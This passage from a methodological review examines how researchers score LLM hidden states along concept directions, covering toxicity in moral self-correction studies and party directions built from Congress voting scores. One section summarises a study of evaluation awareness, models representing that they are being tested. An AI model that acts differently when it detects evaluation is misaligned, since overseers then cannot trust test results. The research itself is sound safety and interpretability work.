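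So the change in score could be much stronger evidence than either score alone. Confirming this would require the length of a − b, which the paper doesn't report, and the difference in score at a single layer. The published values of 0.98 and 1.03 are the best and worst from layer 23 on, so they may come from different layers.

### A vector common to all hidden states

Hidden states often share a large component that is present whatever the text says. If m is this common vector at a given layer and r is what distinguishes one text from the others, then h = m + r and

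u · h = u · m + u · r.

The term u · m is the same for every text, but it affects the level of every score.

Suppose hidden states have a length of about 10, with a common vector m of length 9.8 and remainders r of length 2. Let u · m be −0.1, and let u · r be −0.2 for the baseline and +0.3 with self-correction. The cosines are then −0.03 and +0.02, as in the published scores. If u · m were +3 instead, the cosines would be 0.28 and 0.33. The difference between them would still be 0.05, but both states would look clearly non-toxic even though neither text had changed.

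Centring removes this problem. The researcher averages the hidden states of a broad set of reference texts at each layer and subtracts that average before calculating the cosine. In the example, this leaves the remainders, with cosines of −0.10 and +0.15, so the difference grows from 0.05 to 0.25. The centred scores are relative to the reference texts, so angry forum posts would give a different zero point from news articles.

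The common vector is an even bigger problem for the bias scores, because the hidden states of the biased statements contain it too. With the lengths above, the cosine similarity between any two hidden states is between 0.92 and 1.00, regardless of the texts' content. The size of the common vector in Mistral 7B would have to be measured, but if it is large, a similarity of −1 is unattainable, and failing to reach it isn't evidence of remaining immorality.

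### Random directions as a baseline

The 1/64 figure assumes that the direction doesn't tend to line up with the hidden states. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so the safest way to find the chance level is to repeat the whole experiment with random directions in place of the concept direction.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether six open models, with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, represent that they are being tested. They built a separate direction at each layer from 16 contrast pairs, in which one text presents a task as coming from a real user and the other presents it as part of an evaluation. They then scored new prompts by projecting them onto each direction, and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated test questions from ordinary requests. AUROC is the probability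 that a randomly chosen prompt from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Each model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so the separation depends on the specific direction used.

The same baseline undermined an apparent correlation between how test-like a prompt scored and whether the model wrote that someone might be testing it. The strongest correlation at any layer of any model was 0.188, but searching many layers for the highest value also produces correlations by luck. Only Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124) exceeded their baselines. In the other four models, a random direction reached a higher peak than the real one. The test also had few positive examples, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of such awareness.

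The equivalent test for the toxicity profiles would score the same prompts along, say, 1,000 random directions and report where the real profile falls among them. A stricter test would use directions from classifiers trained on Jigsaw comments with shuffled labels. These directions would reflect how hidden states vary across the comments but carry no information about toxicity.

### One direction applied to every layer

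The researchers don't state which layer they trained the toxicity classifier on, and they don't link to code that would show it. They say only that they followed Andrew Lee and colleagues, whose probe used the last layer. If the researchers did the same, they applied a last-layer direction to all 32 layers.

Suppose toxic and harmless texts differ at layer ℓ by an amount g, entirely along that layer's own toxicity direction u(ℓ). A direction u(L) from the last layer registers a difference of only

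g × (u(L) · u(ℓ)).

If the two directions have a cosine of 0.2, a difference of 0.25 shrinks to 0.05. If they are perpendicular, the difference disappears, and if their cosine is negative, it changes sign, so a fall in toxicity looks like a rise. The hidden states at layer ℓ may also vary along u(L) for reasons unrelated to toxicity. A flat profile in the early layers could therefore mean that the model doesn't yet distinguish the texts, or that u(L) isn't a valid direction there.

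The toxicity direction comes from the last layer, so it might only start to work near the end of the model. The researchers took the bias vectors from each layer separately, so those vectors match the hidden states they measure. The mismatch between the toxicity direction and earlier layers could explain why the transition comes at layer 23 for toxicity and at layer 15 for bias. The researchers say the delay occurs because generating text is harder than choosing among three answers. Training a toxicity classifier at every layer would distinguish the two explanations. If the profiles still separated at layer 23, the mismatch could not be the cause.

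### Measuring the shift instead of the level

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built the toxicity probe, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* by measuring the change between rounds. They tested six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters, including an instruction-trained Mistral 7B. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the first response, did the same for the corrected response, and subtracted the first average from the second, which cancels any vector common to both.

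They compared the resulting shift with a difference of class means that points from toxic texts toward harmless ones. The shift pointed toward the harmless side when the instruction was to be less toxic and toward the toxic side when it was to be more toxic. The result held when the direction came from Jigsaw comments instead of RealToxicity prompts. A neutral control, an instruction to be more concise, produced a shift that aligned less with the direction. The original study lacks this control, so its results don't separate the effect of a moral instruction from the effect of any extra instruction.

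Lee and colleagues also report that random directions gave cosines of about 0.001. This figure understates how large a cosine can be by chance, because it averages 100 draws whose positive and negative values cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, the average of 100 random cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.0016, while a single random cosine has one of 0.016. A concept direction is a single direction, so its cosine should be compared with 0.016. Heidari and colleagues avoided this problem in their correlation tests by reporting the highest value among their random draws.

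To test whether the shift affects behaviour, Lee and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the model wrote a first response, with no correction instruction in the prompt. At the best setting for each model, this reduced toxicity more than the correction instruction did in all six models, which suggests that the shift is not superficial.

The shift is still weak evidence about a stance. It is measured between a more toxic response and a less toxic one, so it should point in the non-toxic direction simply because the texts differ. Running both responses through the model without the correction instruction would show how much of the shift comes from the text alone. Instructions also moved the models easily in both directions. One reduced Mistral's average toxicity from 0.268 to 0.072 on toxic prompts, and another raised it from 0.022 to 0.729 on harmless ones. These changes suggest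 that Mistral was following instructions, so they don't reveal an orientation of its own.

### Evidence from the responses themselves

The evidence that self-correction is superficial is stronger in the model's responses than in its hidden states. Guangliang Liu and his colleagues examined responses to 300 RealToxicity prompts and found that in 87% of them the model tended to keep its earlier text and add harmless sentences after it, often without removing the toxic phrase. In their main example, the first completion reports that US Soccer suspended the goalkeeper Hope Solo for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". The second repeats the sentence and adds that many people considered the remark toxic and that Solo had apologised. The third adds a comment on the effect of her behaviour.

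The model was asked for a less toxic completion, and it followed that instruction poorly by leaving the insult in place. Adding neutral text may lower an automated toxicity score without removing anything offensive. The researchers also conclude that the model fails to recognise the immoral phrase, but in their example the added sentence explicitly describes the remark as toxic, which suggests that the model does recognise it. The completion is also a news report that quotes an insult, which is different from making one.

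*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, looks for the shortcut in training texts instead of hidden states. It first tests whether models that give an unbiased answer can also identify the stereotype involved. When the models had successfully corrected their answers, they identified the stereotyped group correctly in 63 to 67% of cases, on a yes-or-no question where guessing would give about 50%.

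The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on short texts with up to three parts: a situation, a statement that it involves a stereotype, and an action such as treating men and women equally. Texts without the statement gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, in nine of ten experiments. Leaving out the action reduced accuracy. With a longer explanation of the stereotype, the 1-billion-parameter model was less accurate than before fine-tuning in four of five categories. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to self-correct from a situation and a recommended action without being aware of the stereotype.

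These results support a narrower version of the superficial hypothesis, in which giving an unbiased answer and explaining what was wrong with a biased one are partly separate abilities. They don't confirm the claim about hidden states, because the main experiments measure only answers. The action in the training texts also resembles the instruction in the test prompt, so its benefit may come from the matching format. And fine-tuning shows what a model can learn from particular texts, which may differ from how an untuned model responds to an instruction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, where they train models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to identify what is wrong with a reply before revising it.

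## One averaged score per round of self-correction

The study of Mistral 7B compared toxicity scores layer by layer. A companion study by much of the same group averaged the scores over all layers and followed the average through ten rounds of self-correction. It first appeared in June 2024 as *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) and was revised in October 2025 as *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers conclude that moral instructions activate a moral concept inside the model, that this makes the model less uncertain, and that its answers therefore stop changing. The first step of this argument depends on what the averaged score measures.

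### Ten rounds with Zephyr-7B

The model is Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. As in the Mistral study, it completes RealToxicity prompts over ten rounds. The conversation accumulates, so the input at round 10 contains the original prompt, all ten instructions and nine earlier completions. The toxicity of the completions fell and levelled off within six rounds on average.

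As before, Liu and colleagues took the toxicity direction from a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments and the stereotype direction from biased statements. At each round, they calculated the similarity between the relevant direction and the hidden states at every layer, then averaged the results.

They ran the toxicity task under three conditions:

- Moral instructions throughout, which ask for non-toxic and then less toxic completions, as in the Mistral study.
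- Immoral instructions throughout. The first asks for "toxic and harmful content", and the later ones ask for a completion that is "much more toxic".
- Moral instructions, with immoral ones inserted at rounds 2, 5 and 8.

### Convergence and irreversibility

The researchers report that the score settles after several rounds, which they call convergence. It settles on the moral side with moral instructions and on the toxic side with immoral ones, where it is more toxic than the score for prompts with no correction instruction. In the third condition, the score became much more toxic as soon as an immoral instruction appeared, even when every earlier instruction had been moral.

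The second finding, called irreversibility, is that an activated moral concept stays moral for as long as the instructions do. The name is misleading, because one sentence can reverse the score in the third condition. If the earlier rounds had given the model a lasting moral orientation, we would expect some resistance to a single contrary instruction. The immediate jump is more consistent with a score that follows the latest instruction.

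Convergence could also be a product of averaging. The main text gives no rule for combining tokens. Suppose the score is an average over every token in the conversation, each round adds the same number of tokens, the tokens of round 1 score 0 and all later tokens score 1. The average at round *k* is then

(*k* − 1) / *k*,

which is 0 at round 1, 0.50 at round 2, 0.67 at round 3 and 0.90 at round 10. The curve flattens even though every new round scores exactly the same. The third condition offers a way to check this. Under this rule the newest round makes up half of the text at round 2 but only an eighth at round 8, so the effect of an immoral instruction should shrink to about a quarter. If the jumps are equally large at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the explanation fails.

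### Two descriptions of the same score

Each version of the study describes the toxicity score in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the researchers use the classifier's weights for the non-toxic class and average over all layers. In the appendix, they use the weights for the toxic class and the "final hidden state" of the input text.

If the two sets of weights are exact opposites, switching the class reverses the sign of the score, so a cosine of +0.02 becomes −0.02. The differences between conditions keep their size, but a fall in toxicity looks like a rise. If the weights also contain the random remnant described earlier, both sets share it, so the two curves aren't mirror images and could move in the same direction. Readers can't identify the class by checking which way the immoral condition moved, because that assumes the result the experiment tests.

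The choice of layers can change the result more. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so a rise of 0.05 at the last layer alone raises the average by only 0.0016, while the same rise at each of the other 31 layers raises it by 0.048 without changing the last-layer score. If the researchers trained the classifier on the last layer, as Andrew Lee and colleagues did, almost all of the average comes from layers where nobody has checked that the direction still measures toxicity.

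"Final hidden state" might instead mean the hidden state of the last token. The two descriptions of the layers would then be compatible, because the researchers would have taken that token's hidden state at every layer and averaged over the layers. The contradiction about the class of the weights would remain.

### From many hidden states to one number

Computing a stance score requires choosing how to combine values across tokens, how to combine them across layers, and what scale to use. Each choice can change the score even when the model and the concept direction stay the same.

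**Tokens.** If h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states of a text's *n* tokens at one layer, the most common rules are

- last token: u · hₙ
- mean: (u · h₁ + … + u · hₙ) / *n*
- maximum: the largest of u · h₁, …, u · hₙ.

If a text of 100 tokens contains one insult that scores 5 and every other token scores 0, the mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. The last-token score is 0, although in a real model attention would probably carry some information about the insult to the end. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the mean dilutes signals that appear in only a few tokens, while the maximum is sensitive to outliers. In its tests, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that takes the highest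 average over a sliding window of tokens. A short toxic passage still raises this score, but a single stray token has less effect than it would with the maximum.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 such rules on 17 concepts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.764 for the last token and 0.770 for the mean. The gap was wider in Mistral-7B, with scores of 0.751 and 0.768. The best rule overall reached 0.780, and it beat the last token by much more, 0.042 to 0.113, on concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity. The method for building the direction mattered more than the token rule. A difference of class means averaged 0.737, logistic regression 0.731 and the weakest method 0.591.

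These figures come from texts similar to the training texts, but a stance score depends on how well the direction transfers to other texts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared token-selection and averaging rules for probes that detect uncertainty in a model's answers. Averaging over the response and using only its last token worked about equally well on familiar data, but averaging worked better on unfamiliar data. A randomly chosen token was about as robust as the last one.

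Measurement should also use the same rule as training for averaging or selecting hidden states. Andrew Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on averages over whole comments. Applying such a direction to the last token of a prompt adds another kind of transfer, because a single hidden state may lie well outside the range of the averages.

Averaging the hidden states and then projecting gives the same score as averaging the tokens' projections. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its basic linear probe as the average of the token scores, which equals the score of the average hidden state. With cosines, the two calculations can give different results. For example, if the concept direction is u = (1, 0) and two tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 3), their cosines with u are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The average hidden state is (0.5, 1.5), and its cosine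 with u is 0.32. A paper that reports a mean cosine therefore needs to state which calculation it used.

A researcher can use one layer, average over all layers, or give every layer's score to a second classifier. One layer is the easiest to interpret, provided the researcher chooses it on labelled texts before looking at the new task. If the researcher instead picks the layer with the largest effect afterwards, that effect is more likely to be due to chance. Averaging avoids the choice of layer but treats every layer as equally valid, and opposite changes at different layers can cancel. The 32 scores are also not 32 independent measurements, because each layer's hidden state contains most of the one before it.

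*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) combines tokens first and layers second, and can learn a weight for each layer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) instead describes the shape of the profile across layers. It trains a separate probe at each layer and reports the mean accuracy, the highest accuracy and the centre of mass, which is the average layer number weighted by accuracy. For recognising that one word is a more general term for another, the mean accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.66 and the peak was 0.75. Averaging makes more sense here than for a stance score, because each probe is fitted to its own layer and an accuracy of 0.7 means the same thing at every layer.

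Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, so an average of projections can reflect mainly the late layers, while an average of cosines gives every layer the same weight. A third option is a standardised score, which subtracts the average projection of a set of reference texts at that layer, much like centring, and then divides by the standard deviation of those reference projections.

The following example, which is original to this report, shows one text at three layers. The reference values are invented.

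| Layer | Length of hidden state | Cosine | Projection | Reference average | Reference standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | +0.05 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.1 | +2.0 |
| Middle | 40 | +0.05 | +2.0 | +1.2 | 0.4 | +2.0 |
| Late | 200 | −0.02 | −4.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Average over layers | | +0.027 | −0.5 | | | +1.67 |

The mean cosine is positive and the mean projection is negative. If u is a toxicity direction, one researcher could report that the model leans toward toxicity and another that it leans away, using the same hidden states. The late layer determines the sign of the mean projection because its hidden state is five times as long as the next longest. The late projection is negative, but ordinary texts score even lower at that layer. The standardised scores therefore place this text on the toxic side at all three layers, which neither average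 shows.

Yu-Ting Lee and colleagues, who measured shifts between responses in their study of self-correction, dealt with the same problem in their steering experiments. They scaled each added vector to the median length of the hidden states at its layer, so a given strength meant the same relative change at every layer.

Raw projections are even less comparable between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured how much hidden states vary among texts of the same class. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Along a typical direction, a projection difference of 1 would be about ten standard deviations in Llama and less than a fiftieth of one in Gemma.

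### Predicting uncertainty from the layer profile

Liu and colleagues plotted their curves from the mean score over layers, but used the separate layer scores to link toxicity to uncertainty. For text completion, they measured semantic uncertainty by sampling several completions, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability spread across the groups. Uncertainty generally fell over the rounds.

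The researchers sampled 2,000 RealToxicity questions and picked two rounds at random from each conversation. They used the change in the layer profile between the two rounds to predict, with a logistic regression, whether uncertainty would rise. Trained on 1,600 questions and tested on 400, the regression was right 83.18% of the time on average over five runs, with a variation of only about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the activated concept strongly influences uncertainty.

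A simpler explanation is that both quantities change with the round number. If the researchers always put the earlier round first, uncertainty usually drops from that round to the later one, so a classifier that always predicts a drop may do well. The study doesn't report how often uncertainty dropped. If the order was random, the classifier only has to recognise which profile came from the later round, and it could do that from anything that changes as the conversation grows, including the conversation's length.

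Uncertainty probably also falls because the model copies its earlier text. In the Mistral study, the model mostly kept that text and added to it. Once the context contains nine of the model's own completions, its next completions will probably resemble each other whether the instructions are moral or not.

Using the same two rounds for every question, say 1 and 4, would remove the effect of the round number. Repeating the regression with profiles along random directions would then show whether the result depends on toxicity. The signs of the regression's 32 weights also matter, because logistic regression can use a rise at one layer and a fall at another. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that less toxic hidden states go with lower uncertainty. A more direct test would measure uncertainty during ten rounds of immoral instructions. If uncertainty also falls there, the fall doesn't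 require a moral concept.

The researchers also support the link with an equation. For an input x and a response y, they write

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) · p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) · p(immoral | x).

This equation is the law of total probability, which holds for any division into two cases. It stays true if we replace "moral" and "immoral" with "about sport" and "not about sport", so it provides no evidence that morality affects the response. The researchers also call p(y | x) uncertainty, but it is the probability of one response, and uncertainty depends on how probability is spread over all possible responses.

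The 2024 version also includes a mathematical derivation of convergence. Let a be the probability of the moral concept given one instruction alone, and b its probability given one response alone. Each round in the derivation multiplies the probability of the moral concept by a · b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, nine more rounds would reduce it to about 5% of its starting value. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probability approaches zero, but they also require the moral concept to remain more probable than the immoral one. These claims contradict each other because the derivation includes only two concepts, whose probabilities add up to one, so the more probable concept must stay above one half.

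The error comes from multiplying probabilities without rescaling them to add up to one. If the parts of the conversation are independent once we know the concept, Bayes' rule gives the opposite result. Each instruction that favours the moral concept multiplies its odds by more than one, so repeated moral instructions push its probability toward one. That would also produce a curve that levels off. The 2025 version omits the derivation.

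### An activated concept or a description of the text

Liu and colleagues define a latent concept as the moral orientation that underlies an input text. Under this definition, the score measures a property of the text, which is the content reading. But their conclusion requires that the concept is active in the model and drives what the model writes next.

The text changes in every condition. The immoral instructions call for toxic content, and the resulting completions stay in the conversation. By round 10, the immoral condition contains nine completions written to such instructions, so even a perfect detector of toxic text with no disposition of its own would score the two conversations differently.

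The later moral and immoral instructions both contain the word "toxic" and differ mainly in whether they ask for less or more toxicity, so a score that only counted toxic vocabulary would barely distinguish them. If the researchers measured the input before the model replied, the immediate jump after an immoral instruction also can't come from a toxic reply to that instruction. Zephyr-7B probably represents what the user is asking for, but that doesn't show it is inclined to comply.

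Several controls would separate these possibilities. One is to create a moral and an immoral conversation and end each with either a moral or an immoral instruction. Comparing the scores of the four resulting inputs would show how much of the score comes from the accumulated text and how much from the latest request. Another is to have the user quote the immoral instruction and ask for a French translation of it. The words are nearly the same, but the user isn't asking for a toxic completion, so a similar score would support the content reading. To support the disposition reading, the score would have to predict the toxicity of the next completion across inputs with the same instruction and equally toxic text.

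A further control is to replay a conversation that the model did not write. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers and measured it as the model read a yes or no answer. In a replayed conversation about the model's own consciousness, answers on that topic that had scored as factual at the start later scored as non-factual, and vice versa. Scores for answers to general science questions mostly stayed the same. The results were similar when Gemma itself took part in a similar conversation.

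So a score can reverse during a conversation even if the model wrote none of it. The score doesn't simply follow the text, though, since science fiction stories, clearly presented as fiction, shifted the scores far less. When the conversation was an argument between two language models, the scores went back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers suggest that the direction reflects the role the model is playing at that moment, which is closest to the speaker reading. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and small in the 4-billion one, so it may not be strong in a model the size of Zephyr-7B.

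These results also raise doubts about using one direction for all ten rounds. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and an ethics direction, which had been fitted without that prompt, reversed within a few exchanges. A toxicity direction trained on isolated comments might also measure something different at round 8 than at round 1. To check, a researcher could add the same abusive and friendly comments to the end of the conversation at each round. If the direction no longer separates them, the scores from that round can't be compared with earlier ones.

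### Shifts measured on the responses alone

Yu-Ting Lee and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring shifts only over the tokens of the responses, although attention can still carry information from an instruction into those tokens. The stronger moral instruction forbids hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and the stronger immoral one demands them, so the two share most of their offensive vocabulary. The shifts still pointed in opposite directions, which rules out vocabulary in the instructions as the main cause.

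Their results also show less gradual change than the ten-round curves suggest. In Zephyr-7B-beta, a close relative of the model in the convergence study, average toxicity fell from 0.238 to 0.105 in the first round of correction, then to 0.088, 0.079 and 0.078 in the next three. The first round accounts for 83% of the total fall. With instructions this explicit, later rounds changed little, and the researchers used only the first shift in the rest of their analysis.

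The convergence study has no equivalent of their steering test, in which adding this shift reduced toxicity. Even that test doesn't show that a toxicity score measures the part of the shift that reduced toxicity. The shift includes every difference between the two responses, and its component along the toxicity direction may be a small part. Adding the shift without that component would show how much of the effect depends on it.

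*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a similar test for values such as benevolence and power, comparing directions for the values a model expresses by itself (intrinsic) with directions for those it expresses when a prompt asks for them (prompted). Removing everything the prompted direction shared with the intrinsic one shortened it by 32 to 73%, but the remainder still steered the model well. The intrinsic direction often lost most of its effect when the part it shared with the prompted one was removed. Instructions may therefore work partly through components that a direction for the model's own values would miss.

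The two self-correction studies also compute their directions differently, with Lee and colleagues using the difference of class means and Liu and colleagues using classifier weights. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the difference of means to one that adjusts for variation within each class, as a classifier tends to do. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that best steered the output were at least as close to the difference of means as the directions that best detected the concept. A classifier's direction may therefore detect toxic text well but be a poor guide to what changes the output.

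Lee and colleagues' instructions could provide a sharper test of disposition. Their weaker immoral instruction asks for a "toxic, offensive and harmful" completion but leaves out the demand for hate speech. In Zephyr-7B-beta, it raised average toxicity only from 0.020 to 0.085, while the stronger version raised it from 0.018 to 0.601. A score measured just before the reply should be high for both instructions if it reflects the request, and much higher for the stronger one if it reflects what the model is about to write.

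## A party direction trained on members of the US Congress

Toxicity labels depend on what annotators find offensive, but political labels can be firmer because every member of the US Congress has a party and a public voting record. Two studies have each used these political labels to build a left-to-right direction. Both directions identify a politician's side well and can steer a model's output toward one side, but these results don't establish that either direction measures which way a model leans without steering.

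### Voting scores and attention heads

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) studied three chat models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. Its labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes on bills. The main score runs from −1 for the most liberal lawmakers to 1 for the most conservative. The study covered all 552 people associated with the Congress of 2019 to 2021, including replacements, non-voting delegates and the president.

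For each politician, the researchers asked the model to generate a statement by that person and started its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The prompts differed only in the name, so the probe could succeed only if the model associated the name with a political position.

The probes read the outputs of attention heads, not hidden states. The attention step in each layer of these models has 32 heads, each of which produces a vector of 128 numbers before the layer combines them. With 32 layers, a model has 1,024 heads, and Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each. Because the label is a number and not a class, they used ridge regression, which finds the weights θ that minimise

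Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖².

Here x is the head's output for one lawmaker, y is that lawmaker's score, and the second term penalises large weights.

The researchers fitted each probe on half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the lawmakers in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Most of the heads that predicted well were in the middle layers. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the correlations to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

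Two controls support these results. Non-linear probes reached correlations of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872, about the same as linear probes, so a linear direction captures most of the information about the score in the heads. Shuffling the scores among the lawmakers lowered the best correlation to about 0.15.

### How much of the correlation comes from party

A correlation of 0.87 sounds as if the probes place each lawmaker precisely on a scale, but knowing the party alone goes most of the way. Suppose the two parties are equally large and every Republican has a more conservative voting score than every Democrat, which is roughly true of this Congress. Suppose also that the probe separates the parties perfectly. If *r* is the Spearman correlation within each party, the correlation over all lawmakers is

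0.75 + 0.25 × *r*.

A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would therefore still reach 0.75. The published values of 0.864 to 0.885 imply an *r* of about 0.5. By this estimate, the probes separate the parties very well but are only moderately good at ranking members of the same party by how extreme they are. Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within each party, which would show whether this estimate is right.

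Whether the direction represents ideology or party matters when the text comes from neither party, as with most text a language model writes. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left-right axis can also merge separate political concepts.

### Transfer to news outlets, foreign parties and portraits

The models may have seen published DW-NOMINATE scores during training, so the probes could be picking up memorised scores. Kim and colleagues tested this with 400 US news outlets. They asked each model for a statement from a news source, started the reply with the outlet's name, and applied the 32 best probes without retraining them. They then compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate articles. The correlations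 were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets have no voting record, so the direction must capture something more general than memorised voting scores.

Transfer to other countries was weaker. Across 411 parties from around the world, the Llama-2 probes' predictions correlated at 0.531 with left-right scores from party manifestos. Correlations were above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries. A direction fitted to American politics therefore can't serve as a general measure of left and right.

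*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a University of Chicago master's thesis, extended the transfer to images. Zhang fitted the probes to lawmakers' names and applied them to Qwen3-VL, a model that also processes images, as it described 550 official portraits of members of Congress. The probe score, averaged over each image, had a correlation of 0.54 with the member's voting score. Zhang notes that the model may simply recognise the people.

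All three tests have the same structure. The prompt identifies a person or organisation, and the score reflects what the model associates with it.

### Projections to the right of zero, essays to the left of centre

Kim and colleagues also used the probes to monitor text with no assigned author. In one example, Mistral wrote an essay on immigration that gave the arguments for it and then the arguments against, without taking a side. The output of one head's probe was liberal while the model described the benefits of immigration and conservative while it described the problems.

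The researchers then had each model write 90 essays on nine disputed topics, such as abortion and gun control, without asking for a viewpoint. They averaged the outputs of the 96 best probes over the essays and got 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. Positive values are conservative, so the researchers describe Mistral as slightly more right-leaning than the other two.

In a separate experiment, they asked the models for statements on the same topics and started each reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative the statements were. Without any steering, all three models' statements were, on average, on the liberal side of the scale. (The printed rating prompt numbers the scale in the opposite direction from the results, so the researchers presumably reversed the ratings. Their examples fit this, since unsteered Llama-2 supports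 same-sex marriage and a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants.)

The projections are to the right of zero, while the statements are to the left of centre. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two experiments used different prompts and a summary of a debate may differ in slant from a statement of belief. The zero point of the projection also has no clear meaning in the essays. The probe has no constant term, so its weights alone must produce the right average score on the training prompts. Those prompts were identical apart from the name and shared a large common vector. Essays have a different common vector. If this difference adds 0.15 to every projection, a model whose essays are balanced will appear to lean further right than Mistral does.

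A researcher could set a better zero point by running liberal and conservative essays on the same topics through each model and treating the midpoint between their average scores as neutral. The essay scores would also put the models on a common scale. Token scores vary almost twice as much in Mistral as in the other two models, with a standard deviation of 0.649 compared with about 0.35. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity of perspectives, but it could also mean that Mistral's heads produce larger numbers.

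### Steering essays and other tasks

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added the probe weights to the outputs of the best heads at every token. They replaced x with

x + ασθ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's output and α ranges from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). Beyond this range, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. With three models, nine issues, seven values of α and six choices of how many heads to steer, they generated 1,134 statements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum on a sample of 21 texts.

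When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering also worked on two events from after Llama-2's training data ended, with correlations of 0.479 for a nuclear energy law and 0.470 for a car workers' strike. This is stronger evidence than the subtraction of the toxicity direction, because steering had to move the text in opposite directions for positive and negative α. Steering also changed the substance of the text. Llama-2 supported the nuclear law as a way to rely less on Russia and China when steered to the right, and emphasised the climate and marginalised communities when steered to the left.

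The effect of steering also depended on which layers the heads were in. In Llama-2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering those in the last 11 gave −0.022. One head in layer 26 was still among the ten best predictors of voting scores, with a correlation of 0.84. The late layers contain information about party that seems to have little influence on the slant of the text, although the test may also have steered fewer heads there. A stance score that includes these heads could partly measure information the model isn't using.

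Zhang's thesis shows that the effect of steering also depends on the task. Zhang steered three models in the same way and asked them whether 240 political statements had a liberal or conservative bias. The table gives the correlation between α and the average answer. According to Zhang, a negative value means a model steered left called more statements conservative, as if its own position had become the centre. A positive value means it called more statements liberal.

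| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | +0.88 | +0.43 | −0.55 | +0.94 | +0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | −0.67 | +0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The thesis describes a coding of the answers that would reverse the meaning of the correlations' signs, but under either coding the sign differs between models and changes with the number of heads. Each correlation also summarises only a few averages, so a value near 1 shows a consistent trend but not necessarily a large effect.

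In a second task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Models given the liberal persona chose Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, steering right made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that the persona in the prompt may outweigh the steering, or that voting depends on other representations, such as what the model associates with each candidate. Either way, a direction can reliably change the slant of an essay without controlling everything we would count as a political lean.

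### A probe at every layer, trained on tweets

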